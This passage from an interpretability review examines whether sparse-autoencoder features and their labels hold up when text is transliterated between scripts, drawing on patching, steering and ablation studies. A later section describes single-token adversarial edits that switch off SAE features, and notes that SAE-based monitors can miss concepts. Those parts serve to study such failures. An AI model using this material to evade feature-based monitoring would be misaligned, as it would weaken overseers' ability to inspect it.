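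The same study found that script can affect a model's choice even when the words are identical. When asked to choose an employee from a list of names, most models chose Taiwanese names more often. But when the list contained only six names, identical in both regions except for script, most models chose the Simplified versions more often. For most models, a name's frequency in Common Crawl was not significantly related to how often they chose it. The study concludes that training data, preferences for particular characters and tokenization are too closely connected to separate.

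Script seems to matter much less when the text already contains other clues to its region. In *RegioZH*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,607 questions about local expressions from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Converting the questions to the other script had little effect overall. Accuracy on the Taiwanese questions rose from 61.01% to 61.57% after conversion to Simplified, but on the Hong Kong questions it fell from 10.19% to 8.08%.

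The Hong Kong result is weak evidence. If the questions were split about evenly among the five regions, the drop is about 11 questions out of 520, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The original accuracies for Hong Kong and Taiwan also match those of one model, SeaLLMs-v3-7B, although the analysis is supposed to combine three. The two stronger models scored 66.2% and 39.8% on the Hong Kong questions, so a drop from 10.19% may be little evidence about them.

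Still, the effect may be larger for the Hong Kong questions because they are largely in written Cantonese, which differs from standard Chinese in vocabulary and grammar. Zheng, Wu and colleagues suggest that Traditional characters are one of several Hong Kong cues in the text, so converting them to Simplified leaves a less familiar combination. If so, the relevant frequency is that of Cantonese wording in Simplified characters, which may be low even though Simplified characters are very common.

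They also measured the distance between groups of whole-sentence representations in GLM-4-32B, another of the three models. The distance between informal Hong Kong sentences and informal Simplified sentences from elsewhere was 1.215. Converting the script reduced it to 0.75, and also rewriting the sentences in formal standard Chinese reduced it to 0.11. Script accounted for a substantial part of the difference, but wording accounted for more.

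### Script as a sign of register

Serbian has no comparable regional divide, but the choice of script may vary with the kind of text. Fedorova and colleagues describe Latin as widely used in private communication and in public communication outside government. If Cyrillic is relatively more common in official documents, the training data will contain more Cyrillic text about law than about holidays, even if Cyrillic's overall share is 30%. A feature for tourism might then fail to activate on Cyrillic text more often than a feature for legislation.

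Karne found the Cyrillic disadvantage in every topic group. This is evidence against a strong effect of this kind, but the dataset has no category for official documents.

The collection by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues would allow a better test. Every text in it has an automatically assigned genre label, such as news, legal or forum, and a program can easily tell Cyrillic from Latin letters. A researcher could calculate Cyrillic's share of each genre and check whether features for topics typical of legal texts miss Cyrillic text less often than features for topics typical of forums.

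The problem could be worse for rarer scripts. FineWeb 2 covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 1,320 of them more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on a script mainly through Bible translations may associate that script with religious language. Even if a sentence about football is converted perfectly, a feature for scripture might then fire on it, and a feature for football might not.

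The invented-script experiment could isolate this effect too. For one model, the researcher would choose at random which documents to copy into the script, so that the script carried no information about the subject. For another, the researcher would copy the same number of words from legal documents only. If features for everyday topics failed to activate on text in the invented script more often in the second model, the cause would be the setting, because the script would be equally frequent in both models' training text.

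## Using script pairs to intervene on activations

A feature can fire on both members of a script pair without affecting the model's output for both. It might affect the output in Latin script but have no effect on later layers in Cyrillic, or it might have no effect in either. Karne's overlap figures cannot distinguish these cases, because they only record which features fired.

Research on translation shows how much the features active in a model can differ from the features it uses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, searched Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B for features that start a translation. They tried four combinations of instruction, source language and target language, and in each model 22 features passed their selection in all four. They then doubled each feature's activation at the end of the prompt, or set it to zero, and scored the translations with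 COMET, an automatic quality measure. A feature that starts translations should raise the score when doubled and lower it when removed. In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 did both in all four combinations. It also did so in all 23 combinations that the researchers eventually tested.

The Gemma 3 results are less clear-cut. One feature stood out, but six others also had mostly smaller effects in the expected directions in all four combinations. Removing another feature lowered the score by 10 to 20 points in every combination, but doubling it also lowered the score. The model evidently relies on that feature each time, but not as a switch for translation. Whether a feature seems to have a shared use therefore depends partly on which effect the researcher looks for.

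### What a script pair contributes

Activation patching needs two runs whose inputs differ in a known way, such as the same text in two scripts. The words and meaning are the same in both runs, so if copying activations from one run to the other changes the output, those activations must have carried something that depends on the script.

Script pairs are well suited to finding the parts of a model that control script, but less useful on their own for finding the parts that carry meaning. Copying a disease feature from one version of a sentence into the other should change nothing if the feature works the same way in both, but it would also change nothing if the model ignored the feature. To test whether copying a feature transfers meaning, the two texts must differ in meaning as well as script.

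### Romanized words inside the model

Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, studied what happens inside a model as it prepares to write in a non-Latin script. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. A model normally makes this conversion only after its last layer, by multiplying its activations by a matrix U and turning the resulting scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps early:

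p = softmax(U·h),

where h is the list of activations at the chosen layer and p gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

In one example, Llama 2 7B translates the French word *porte* ("door") into Hindi. The answer is दरवाज़ा, or *darwaza* in Latin letters. Between layers 20 and 29, the logit lens shows fragments of the romanized word, such as *aza*, before Devanagari characters replace them. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanization. They found it in six of the seven languages they measured, including Hindi, Tamil and Georgian, but not in Chinese.

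The fragments do not appear at every step. Saji and colleagues counted how often a romanized fragment had a probability above 0.1 in each of the last ten layers. For most languages, this happened in at most 1% of cases for a word's first token and up to 20% for its last. Very short fragments also counted, so some matches may be accidental. Gurgurov and colleagues later found romanized fragments more often when models transliterated Malayalam words into five other scripts, including Cyrillic and Greek.

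Decoding a romanized fragment from the activations does not show that the model uses it. The matrix U was trained to decode the last layer, so applying it earlier only shows which tokens the activations resemble. The model may produce *darwaza* internally and then convert it to Devanagari, or words that sound alike may just have similar activations. A causal test would remove the romanized component and check whether the Devanagari output gets worse. Neither group did this, and Gurgurov and colleagues treat the logit lens as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output.

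#### Moving a concept between prompts

Saji and colleagues also ran a patching experiment that does test meaning. They gave Gemma 2 9B one prompt to translate a Hindi word into Italian and another to translate a Malayalam word with a different meaning into Italian. They then copied the activations at the last token of the Hindi word, from a chosen layer onwards, into the same place in the Malayalam prompt. If the Hindi word meant "elephant" and the copied activations carried that concept in a usable form, the model should answer the Malayalam prompt with the Italian for "elephant".

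They then repeated the experiment with the Hindi word in Latin letters. At each layer, the copied concept was about as likely to appear in the output as before. The two curves had a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence below 0.01, where zero means the distributions are identical. The same held when the researchers averaged activations from prompts in several Indian languages.

This is good evidence that later layers can use a word's meaning in much the same way whichever script it came from. Having the model answer in Italian also avoids comparing output words that have no tokens in common. But the experiment copies all the activations at a token, so it cannot show that any single feature plays the same role in both scripts. The prompts contained simple words and five worked examples, which probably made the romanized form easier to recognize. Verma and colleagues' translation scores suggest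 that whole romanized sentences are harder to understand.

### A direction for script

Gurgurov and colleagues asked what determines the script of the output. They ran their 900 Hindi and Arabic sentence pairs through four models and averaged the activations for each script at every layer. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a script vector for that layer:

v = (h̄_Latin − h̄_native) / ‖h̄_Latin − h̄_native‖.

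Adding a multiple of v to the residual stream at every layer while a model answered a prompt pushed the output towards Latin script, and subtracting it pushed the output towards the native script. On the 70 separate prompt pairs, a moderate multiple of 0.25 switched the script of most answers in both directions. Switching from Latin to the native script took a smaller multiple and worked more reliably.

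Gurgurov and colleagues also averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and applied the result to other languages. Pushing towards Latin usually romanized the output, whether the language was normally written in Cyrillic, Greek, Thai or Chinese characters. Pushing away from Latin did not consistently lead to any one script. Polish sometimes drifted towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai script and French towards Arabic script. The vector therefore seems to represent a contrast between Latin and all other scripts, though an average over more script pairs might behave differently.

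### Five attention heads

A researcher can control the script with the script vector, but this doesn't show which parts of the model normally control it. To find them, Gurgurov and colleagues patched individual attention heads. An attention block contains several heads, and each adds its own result to the residual stream.

The search used 50 script pairs. For each pair, the researchers copied one head's activations at the last token from one run to the other and measured the change in

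m = log(P(native) / P(Latin)),

where P(native) is the probability that the next token begins with a native-script character and P(Latin) the probability that it begins with a Latin one. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying from Hindi in Devanagari to romanized Hindi revealed a few heads with large effects, all in layers 20 to 30 of 32. The strongest changed m by roughly 2, which multiplies the odds of native script by about seven. In the opposite direction no head stood out, and the changes stayed within about 0.3, a factor of 1.35.

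The researchers then patched the five strongest heads while the model wrote 60-token answers to the 70 held-out prompts:

| When the five heads were patched | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| First generated token only | 36% of answers switched | 4% |
| Every generated token | 100% | 77% |

Patching five random heads, or the five with the weakest effects, never switched the script. Patching two or three of the strong heads mostly failed too. The difference between the rows suggests that the model selects a script repeatedly as it generates text, and that the prompt's script can cause it to switch back after a single patch.

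The heads are enough to change the script, but the model often keeps to the same script without them. When Gurgurov and colleagues set the ten strongest heads to zero on Devanagari prompts, only 20% of answers switched to Latin, so other parts of the model must have kept the rest in Devanagari. On Latin prompts, zeroing the heads never changed the script. Gurgurov and colleagues see this as a sign that Latin is the default and that native-script output needs a specific signal to override it. That would also explain why it is easier to patch towards Devanagari, which adds such a signal, than towards Latin, which mostly removes one.

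This account fits Llama 3.1 8B better than Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model. The effects were sometimes weaker in the 70B model, possibly because more than ten heads share the task.

#### Other languages

The heads that mattered for Hindi largely matched those for Arabic, although the two native scripts are unrelated. Gurgurov and colleagues also tested these heads on Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese, with ten questions per language. They copied activations from script pairs in the language being tested, so only the choice of heads carried over from Hindi or Arabic. Patching at every token switched the script in most of these languages, though switching to Latin was again less reliable. In a published Thai example, patching turned a romanized answer into Thai script but failed to do the reverse.

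#### Does the meaning survive?

Gurgurov and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-8B, rate the relevance and coherence of the answers produced with the script vector from 0 to 2. The steered model answered the Hindi question about time management, for example, with sensible advice in Latin letters. The ratings can detect nonsense, but they don't show whether the intervention changed an answer's meaning. Transliterating the steered answer back and comparing it with the unsteered one would be a stricter check.

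The evidence that patching the heads preserves meaning is a set of examples, and in some of them more than the script changes. In one, given a Marathi prompt in Devanagari for a short story, the patched model writes the story in Latin letters, but in Hindi.

In the reverse example, the same request is given in romanized Marathi. The unpatched model answers in Hindi and appears to take *gosht* ("story") for the Hindi word for meat, since it starts to describe a recipe. Patching switches the answer to Marathi in Devanagari, but the model still writes about a supposed speciality called *gosht sanga*. The heads, or the switch in script that they cause, evidently affect the choice of language as well. The misreading of *gosht* remains after patching, which suggests that some other mechanism determined how the model interpreted the prompt.

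### Removing language-specific neurons

Verma and colleagues had found little overlap between the language-selective neurons for native text and those for romanized text. They then intervened on these neurons, separating those selected in both forms from those selected only in the native script. While a model processed Hindi, they replaced the neurons' activations with their average values on English text, and vice versa.

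They measured the effect with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss (the average of −log p over the tokens). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The table gives the perplexity after the intervention divided by the perplexity before it, so a value above 1 normally means that the model got worse:

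| Text | Neurons replaced | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Selected in both forms | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| English | Selected in native script only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| Hindi | Selected in both forms | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Hindi | Selected in native script only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |

In the Llama models, the native-only neurons had the larger effects, while replacing equally many random neurons left the ratio between 0.95 and 1.00. However, the effects varied in direction. On Hindi text, the same kind of replacement cut perplexity by more than two thirds in the smaller Llama model and raised it almost eightfold in the larger one.

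Verma and colleagues attribute the ratio of 0.31 to language switching. With its Hindi neurons set to English values, the model often switched from Hindi to fluent English, which it predicts more easily. The lower perplexity therefore doesn't mean that the model got better at Hindi. Verma and colleagues attribute the large increase in the larger Llama model to some continuations switching to other languages, such as Bengali.

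This explanation only works if Verma and colleagues scored text that the model had generated. On a fixed Hindi text, a tendency to switch to English should raise perplexity. They describe the measure only as perplexity on FLORES+ examples. The changes they report also imply that the unmodified 1B model had a perplexity of about 2,400 on ordinary English sentences, where a value below 100 is more typical. The examples of language switching are more convincing than the exact ratios. Gemma's results need particular caution because, in a related experiment, switching off random neurons multiplied its perplexity by between 0.15 and 3.2.

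The paper also draws conflicting conclusions. In the main text, it concludes that neurons unaffected by surface changes matter most for generating text, but in the appendix, it concludes that script-independent neurons are not causally important and that script-related ones matter most. For romanization, the Llama results fit the appendix's conclusion better.

The main text's conclusion rests more on the neurons that Verma and colleagues selected both with the original sentences and with the words of each sentence shuffled. Switching off these neurons multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.8 in the smaller Llama model and 4.3 in the larger one. It also made the smaller model change script within words, as when it wrote the Hindi word for "tenants" as किरायedarों, with Latin letters in the middle that fit its pronunciation. One might expect this if the model had a romanized form available and lost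 some of the machinery that normally keeps its output in Devanagari, but a few examples cannot establish this explanation.

### The same recording in two scripts

Speech recognition provides unusually well-controlled script pairs, because one recording can have a correct transcript in either alphabet. Since the audio is the same for both, differences in how a tokenizer divides the input cannot interfere. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (Shim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to study Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. One part of Whisper processes the audio, and another, the decoder, writes the text.

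The researchers gave the decoder a short sentence in Serbian Latin or Serbian Cyrillic, which encouraged it to transcribe in that alphabet. As in the work on Hindi and Arabic, they took the difference between the average activations for the two scripts and added it at every decoder layer to steer the transcription. The table shows how closely the output matched the correct Cyrillic transcript, where 1 is a perfect match:

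| Whisper model | No help | Cyrillic sentence as prompt | Script vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Large-v2 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The vector normally came from ten recordings, but a single recording worked almost as well. A linear classifier based on the vector also distinguished the scripts at every decoder layer, for Serbian and for Simplified and Traditional Chinese. This is unsurprising in the early layers, because the decoder's input includes the text it has already generated.

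As in the text models, the direction towards Latin carried over to other languages better than the direction towards Cyrillic. The Serbian vector for Latin script raised the match with a standard romanization from about 0.01 to 0.69 for Hindi and 0.67 for Russian. Steering towards Cyrillic reached a match of 0.43 for Italian but no more than 0.19 for Hindi, Greek, Japanese and Korean.

These scores may understate the success, because Whisper often spelled words as they sound. It wrote one Korean phrase as *gachugo itda*, which is closer to the pronunciation than *gajcugo issda*, the standard tool's letter-by-letter spelling.

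### The missing test

Except for the experiment that moved concepts into an Italian translation, these interventions concern what determines the script a model writes in. They show that a researcher can often change the script of an answer while leaving much of its content intact, but not whether a feature for disease does the same thing in Serbian Cyrillic as in Serbian Latin.

A direct test would take the feature's activation from a sentence about disease in one script and add it to a run on an unrelated sentence in the other. If x is the list of activations in the receiving run, d is the feature's direction and a is its activation on the disease sentence, the patched activations are

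x′ = x + a·d.

The researcher would measure how much this raises the probability of disease-related words, then repeat the test with the unrelated sentence in the other script. Because the SAE gives the feature the same direction in both scripts, the patch carries over only one number, a. The test shows whether later layers respond to that direction the same way in both runs. The model could answer in a third language to make the effects comparable. Adding a random direction of the same length would show how much any disturbance changes the answer.

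Features that fire in only one script are good candidates. Feature 4327, labelled "Olympic athletes", fires on Karne's sentence about a skier in Latin script but not in Cyrillic. A researcher could insert its Latin activation into the Cyrillic run and also remove the feature from the Latin run, while asking the model questions about the sentence:

- If both changes affect the answers, the model uses the feature in Latin script and could have used it in Cyrillic.
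- If only the removal has an effect, the Cyrillic run may obtain the same information from other features, or its later layers may not respond to this one.
- If neither has an effect, the questions don't depend on the feature, and its failure to fire in Cyrillic tells us little about how the model handles the sentence.

No study seems to have run this test on a script pair.

### Swapping features between languages

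Tests across languages come closest. *A Universal Vibe?* reports that amplifying features for informal language, chosen because three languages shared them, made the output less formal in those languages and in six others not used to choose the features. This is an example of shared features having a shared effect, though it involves a group of features and a style rather than a single concept.

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested directly whether shared features are interchangeable. They gave five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters school-level maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202 per model.

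For each pair of languages, they replayed both solutions and matched tokens by their distance from the end. They listed the SAE features active at both tokens and gave those features the values from the other language:

x′ = x + Σ (fⱼ(y) − fⱼ(x))·dⱼ,

where x and y are the activations in the two languages, fⱼ and dⱼ are the activation and direction of feature j, and the sum runs over the shared features. If the features are interchangeable, the model's next-token prediction should hardly change. Bogdanov and Huang measured the change with KL divergence and also counted how often the most likely token changed.

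They did this with a standard SAE and with a new type, the geometry-invariant SAE. Its training adds a reward for giving similar features to tokens from the same problem, whatever the language. The first two columns of results below are for the standard SAE. The last shows how often the new SAE reduced the KL divergence per shared feature:

| Model | Active features shared, by layer | Swaps that changed the top token, by layer | Layers where the new SAE helped |
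|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 18–63% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 13–38% | 14 of 14 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% | 11 of 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 9–18% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3 mini | 1–17% | 5–13% | 7 of 20 |

Gemma shares by far the most features, yet swapping them disrupts its predictions the most, partly because each swap changes about 114 features at once, compared with about 6 in Llama. Per shared feature, Gemma's disruption is close to the average for the layers with little sharing. Still, exchanging features between two languages can disrupt predictions even when nine tenths of the active features match.

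The new SAE gives further evidence that similarity and interchangeability are separate properties. It made the features more similar across languages at nearly every layer, by a standard geometric measure, but made swaps less disruptive at only 39 of 78.

Gemma's overlap is also high at baseline, since its solutions to different problems share about 90% of their features. At the layer Bogdanov and Huang checked, taking values from a different problem disrupted the standard SAE's features slightly less than taking them from the same problem, so the shared features there seem to carry little information about the problem. The two shared features that Bogdanov and Huang describe both fire on the full stop after an answer. A shared final token may similarly raise the overlap in Karne's data.

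Disruption is also hard to interpret because each model wrote a separate solution in every language. Two tokens at the same distance from the end may belong to different reasoning steps, and swapping their features should then change the prediction even if the features work identically.

Serbian would remove this problem. A researcher could write one solution in both alphabets and swap the shared features at the end of each corresponding word. If the features are interchangeable, the swap should disrupt the output little. That result would support interchangeability only if setting the same features to zero, or taking their values from a different problem, did change the output. Without that check, features that the model never uses would also pass.

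## What passing or failing the test shows about a feature

Script invariance does not by itself tell a researcher what a feature represents. If the label "diseases and conditions" is right, the feature should fire on both versions of a sentence about disease and on neither version of a sentence about something else. Checking both predictions gives four possible results:

| | Silent in both scripts when the concept is absent | Fires in at least one script when the concept is absent |
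|---|---|---|
| Fires in both scripts when the concept is present | The label fits, at least on these sentences | The feature responds to something broader, or to something that often accompanies the concept |
| Misses at least one script when the concept is present | The feature is narrower than its label, or works less well in one script | The label is a poor guide to the feature |

Sentences about disease can only separate the top row from the bottom one. Separating the columns requires sentences that are not about disease, preferably ones that come close, such as a sentence about a computer virus.

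Some invented counts show how much the columns matter. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 Serbian sentences in both scripts, 50 of them about disease, and tests two features with the label "diseases". One of them actually responds to plain statements on any subject. The other responds to disease, but unreliably:

| Invented feature | Sentences | Fires in both scripts | Fires in Latin only | Fires in neither |
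|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement feature | 50 about disease | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Statement feature | 950 others | 855 | 0 | 95 |
| Disease feature | 50 about disease | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Disease feature | 950 others | 5 | 0 | 945 |

The statement feature responds the same way to both scripts in all 1,000 cases, so it is perfectly script-invariant. However, it fires on 90% of the disease sentences and also on 90% of the others. When it fires, the probability that the sentence is about disease is therefore 45/900, or 5%, the same as the share of disease sentences in the whole set.

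The disease feature does worse on the script test, missing 20% of disease sentences in Latin script and 40% in Cyrillic. Yet 30 of the 35 Cyrillic sentences it fires on, or 86%, are about disease. A researcher who ranked the two features by script invariance would choose the other one, even though it is useless.

Psychologists make a similar distinction when they ask what a questionnaire measures. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that the result does not depend on things that should not affect it. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied both ideas to a direction in models' activations that separates good outcomes from bad ones. The models moved through a text maze in which a wind carried them to a reward or a punishment.

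The researchers fitted the direction on outcomes reported as numbers (+15 or −15) and applied it to outcomes reported in words. It kept at least 87% of its above-chance performance in all five model versions. They also fitted it on outcomes that the maze had announced in advance and applied it to unannounced ones, where it kept only 24% to 55%, although the numerical report at the end was the same. Going from numbers to words is a change of form, much like a change of script, and the direction passed that test but failed the other one.

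### Passing without tracking the concept

A feature can respond alike to both scripts because it tracks something else that transliteration preserves:

- **A broad topic.** In Karne's June data, a feature labelled "news and politics" fired on a sentence about suspected bird flu cases in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic. It missed the Latin version, but a similar feature that fired on both would look like a disease feature on this sentence.
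- **The type of sentence.** Ma and colleagues found candidate reasoning features that responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed. An opener is still an opener in the other alphabet.
- **The language.** In the March study, unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts shared more features than unrelated Serbian and English ones, as one would expect if some features respond to Serbian on any subject.
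- **Names or numbers.** A feature labelled "male names" fired on a sentence about the injuries of two named men in English, Russian and Serbian Latin. A feature for injuries should fire on the same sentence. Numbers are an even easier pass, because transliteration leaves digits unchanged.

Such features may be common. Karne's label filter removed most of the feature-sentence pairs at layer 16, even though the features in them had fired in both English and Russian. The filter mostly rejected labels about spelling, formatting or specific tokens. If features like these can fire on two texts that share no words or alphabet, a change of script alone is unlikely to expose them.

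### Failing although the model keeps the concept

When a feature labeled as responding to disease doesn't activate on a sentence about disease, the prediction based on its label is wrong. The model may still represent the disease in a way that this feature doesn't show.

#### A related feature fires instead

*Tree SAE* gives a simple example of what researchers call feature absorption. As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it, a general feature for female names may stop firing on "Lily" once another feature specializes in that name. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that representing "Lily" takes a direction d₁ for female names and a direction d₂ for the particular name. The SAE can activate two features and add their directions, or it can learn one combined direction for the specialized feature:

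d₂′ = d₁ + d₂.

The reconstruction is the same, but only one feature has to be active. The general feature's top examples give no sign of the gap.

To measure absorption, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize a property such as a word's first letter from the model's activations. They then find words that the probe classifies correctly even though the main feature is inactive, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. Another active feature counts as the absorbing one if it points in nearly the same direction as the probe. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rise with the SAE's width and sparsity. It also notes that the rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and that nobody has estimated how many cases are false positives.

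Absorption could affect the two scripts differently if an SAE had a separate feature for medical text in Serbian Cyrillic, but such text is so rare that a dictionary of 16,384 features probably wouldn't include one. Absorption by subject seems more likely, as when a feature for mice fires instead of one for animals, and that would usually affect both scripts.

#### The SAE has split the concept

In feature splitting, several narrow features each cover part of a concept, and no single feature covers all of it. For example, an SAE may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes.

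The divisions need not make sense to a person. In *DECODE* (2026), an expert compared a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", with one that fired only on "state". The first seemed to cover every such word except "state". Labels written for one feature at a time were accurate but didn't reveal the problem, which the expert saw only by reading the two features side by side.

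When Karne used an SAE with 262,000 features instead of 16,384, overlap fell by a similar amount in every comparison. Karne attributes the drop to sparser activation, but the results are equally compatible with finer feature splitting.

A researcher can allow for feature splitting by testing a group of disease features together and counting a hit if any of them fires. The researcher then needs to run the same test on sentences that don't mention disease, because adding features makes hits more likely on any text.

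#### The activation falls just under the threshold

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often active features turn off when a sentence is paraphrased. They studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features, so a feature can turn off because others outscore it. In GPT-2, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff turned off on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

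Raising k from 32 to 128 made the problem worse for rarely active features, reducing the share that stayed active from 64.5% to 49.7%. The width of the SAE made little difference. Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite: features responded less reliably in wider SAEs and more reliably when more features were active. The studies used different models, SAE types and test texts, so we can't use either to predict how Karne's SAEs behave. Those SAEs don't limit how many features can be active at once, but a feature near its fixed threshold can still become inactive.

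#### Checking whether the model has the concept

A probe can help distinguish all three cases from a real loss of meaning. The researcher would train it to recognize disease from the model's activations on English sentences, then apply it to Serbian in both scripts. If the probe succeeds where the feature fails, the model has kept information about disease and the SAE feature is at fault. If both fail, the model may not have understood the sentence, or the probe may not carry over to Serbian. Training another probe on Serbian Latin would help distinguish these two explanations.

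### Inserting a few words

Ma and colleagues tested their reasoning features with token injection, which takes text that lacks the concept and adds words that strongly activate the feature. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then compared 500 ordinary passages with 500 that had a few strongly activating tokens or short phrases inserted. Each passage had 64 tokens, and a typical insertion had three.

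They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation. The 45% to 90% of candidates that responded include those with effects as small as d = 0.2. Effects were large (d of at least 0.8) in 23% to 66% of candidates in the main experiments and in at most 2% in the older Gemma 2 2B. They also classified each feature using whichever of eight insertion methods worked best, which makes finding an effect more likely.

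In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the candidates' median activation was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning, so for typical activations the inserted words closed only about a third of the gap. They closed almost the whole gap between the averages, which were 417, 550 and 558, but strong activations dominate those averages.

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 features that did not respond to inserted words. Gemini guessed what each feature detected, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

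That is strong evidence against the claim that any of these features tracks reasoning exactly. It is weaker evidence about their usual behaviour, because the search found counterexamples without measuring how often they occur in ordinary text. Because no feature passed, it is also unclear how a good but imperfect concept feature would score. Ma and colleagues allow that a feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning might be spread over many features.

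### Changing one token to do the most damage

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen for its effect on the model or the SAE. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced or added a single token in short texts and used the model's gradients to search for the most disruptive choice. They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, with 200 pairs of texts for each combination of model, SAE and dataset.

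One token was enough to reduce the overlap in top features with the original text to roughly 20–30%, and it could nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text. The researchers also succeeded in switching off individual features in about 90% of attempts.

Probes trained to detect a broad property, such as whether a request was harmful, missed at most 4.5 percentage points more of the altered texts than of the originals. This suggests that the alterations affected the information in the models much less than they affected the SAE readings. However, replacing a word can change what a sentence is about while leaving it harmful, so some of the changes in SAE features may have been correct.

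Replacing one word with a synonym avoids most of that problem. It left 66% to 73% of the top features in place and did not switch any of the individual features the researchers were tracking. Transliterating a whole Serbian sentence left about 79% in place in Karne's March study and 84% in the June one. The models and SAEs differ, but swapping in one synonym may disturb the active features at least as much as changing every letter.

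### Why the tests disagree

Each test changes some properties of a text and keeps others, so it can only reveal dependence on what it changes:

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script pair | Every letter and nearly every word token | Wording, word order and meaning | The feature depends on strings or on a familiar script |
| Sentences without the concept | Meaning | Script and language | The feature responds to something else |
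| Token injection | A few added words | The absence of the concept | Cue words are enough to activate the feature |
| Adversarial change | One token, chosen for its effect | The rest of the text | Someone can manipulate the feature |
| Added context or formatting | The surroundings | The target text | The feature depends on its setting |

A feature can pass the script test without tracking reasoning. For example, a feature that responds to words of hesitation, such as "wait", might fire on both the Latin and Cyrillic spellings of the Serbian word, *čekaj* and *чекај*, but it would also fire if someone inserted *čekaj* into a recipe. A feature that responds only to reasoning could still fail the test if it missed reasoning written in Cyrillic because the model reads that script less well.

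An adversary can also try many tokens and keep those that disrupt the feature most, whereas transliteration produces one fixed alternative, regardless of its effect on the feature. A feature can therefore pass the test on almost every script pair and still be easy for an adversary to switch off.

More generally, how features respond depends on the kind of change made to the text. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, added irrelevant context or formatting to 1,000 English prompts, and separately edited punctuation or individual words. In all 27 SAEs they tested, the added context and formatting caused larger recurring changes in the features than the small edits did. Neither kind of change resembles transliteration, so passing a script test gives little assurance about how a feature behaves when the same request appears inside a longer document.

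### What a more modest label can support

A defender of automatic labels can reply that they describe what a feature typically does on common text, so a miss in Serbian Cyrillic does not make the label "diseases and conditions" false. Karne comes close to this view, concluding that labels describe a feature's behaviour on the inputs the model has seen most. The synonym result also gives this view some support, although the tracked features included the most active ones, which were the least likely to switch off.

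But the weaker claim can also be false. In Karne's hand check, many features had fired on English sentences without the labelled concept. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a different error, where the label is broader than the feature. If a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the dataset, the label will probably mention only "Tom". It will also get a perfect score, because the validation examples come from the same data. When the researchers checked labels against regular expressions, which define a text pattern exactly, about half were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

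If a label does hold on common text, it can support several uses:

- A researcher can search English documents for passages about disease and read the results, since a person will notice the wrong ones.
- A label can suggest a hypothesis about how the model handles ordinary English, which the researcher then tests by intervening on the feature.
- Labels can help people to understand a classifier such as Goodfire's, which doesn't depend on them for its accuracy.

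Features that change when they should not can still be useful. Mei and Ma used such changes to predict which prompts a safety classifier would repeatedly get wrong in new contexts or formats. Using the changes raised the predictions' score from 0.863 to 0.935 in one model and from 0.901 to 0.958 in another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Under the weaker claim, an inactive feature does not show that the concept is absent. When the invented disease feature does not activate on a Cyrillic sentence, the probability that the sentence mentions disease falls from 5% to about 2%. That is good enough for deciding which documents to read first, but a monitor that treated inactivity as the absence of disease would miss 20 of the 50 disease sentences.
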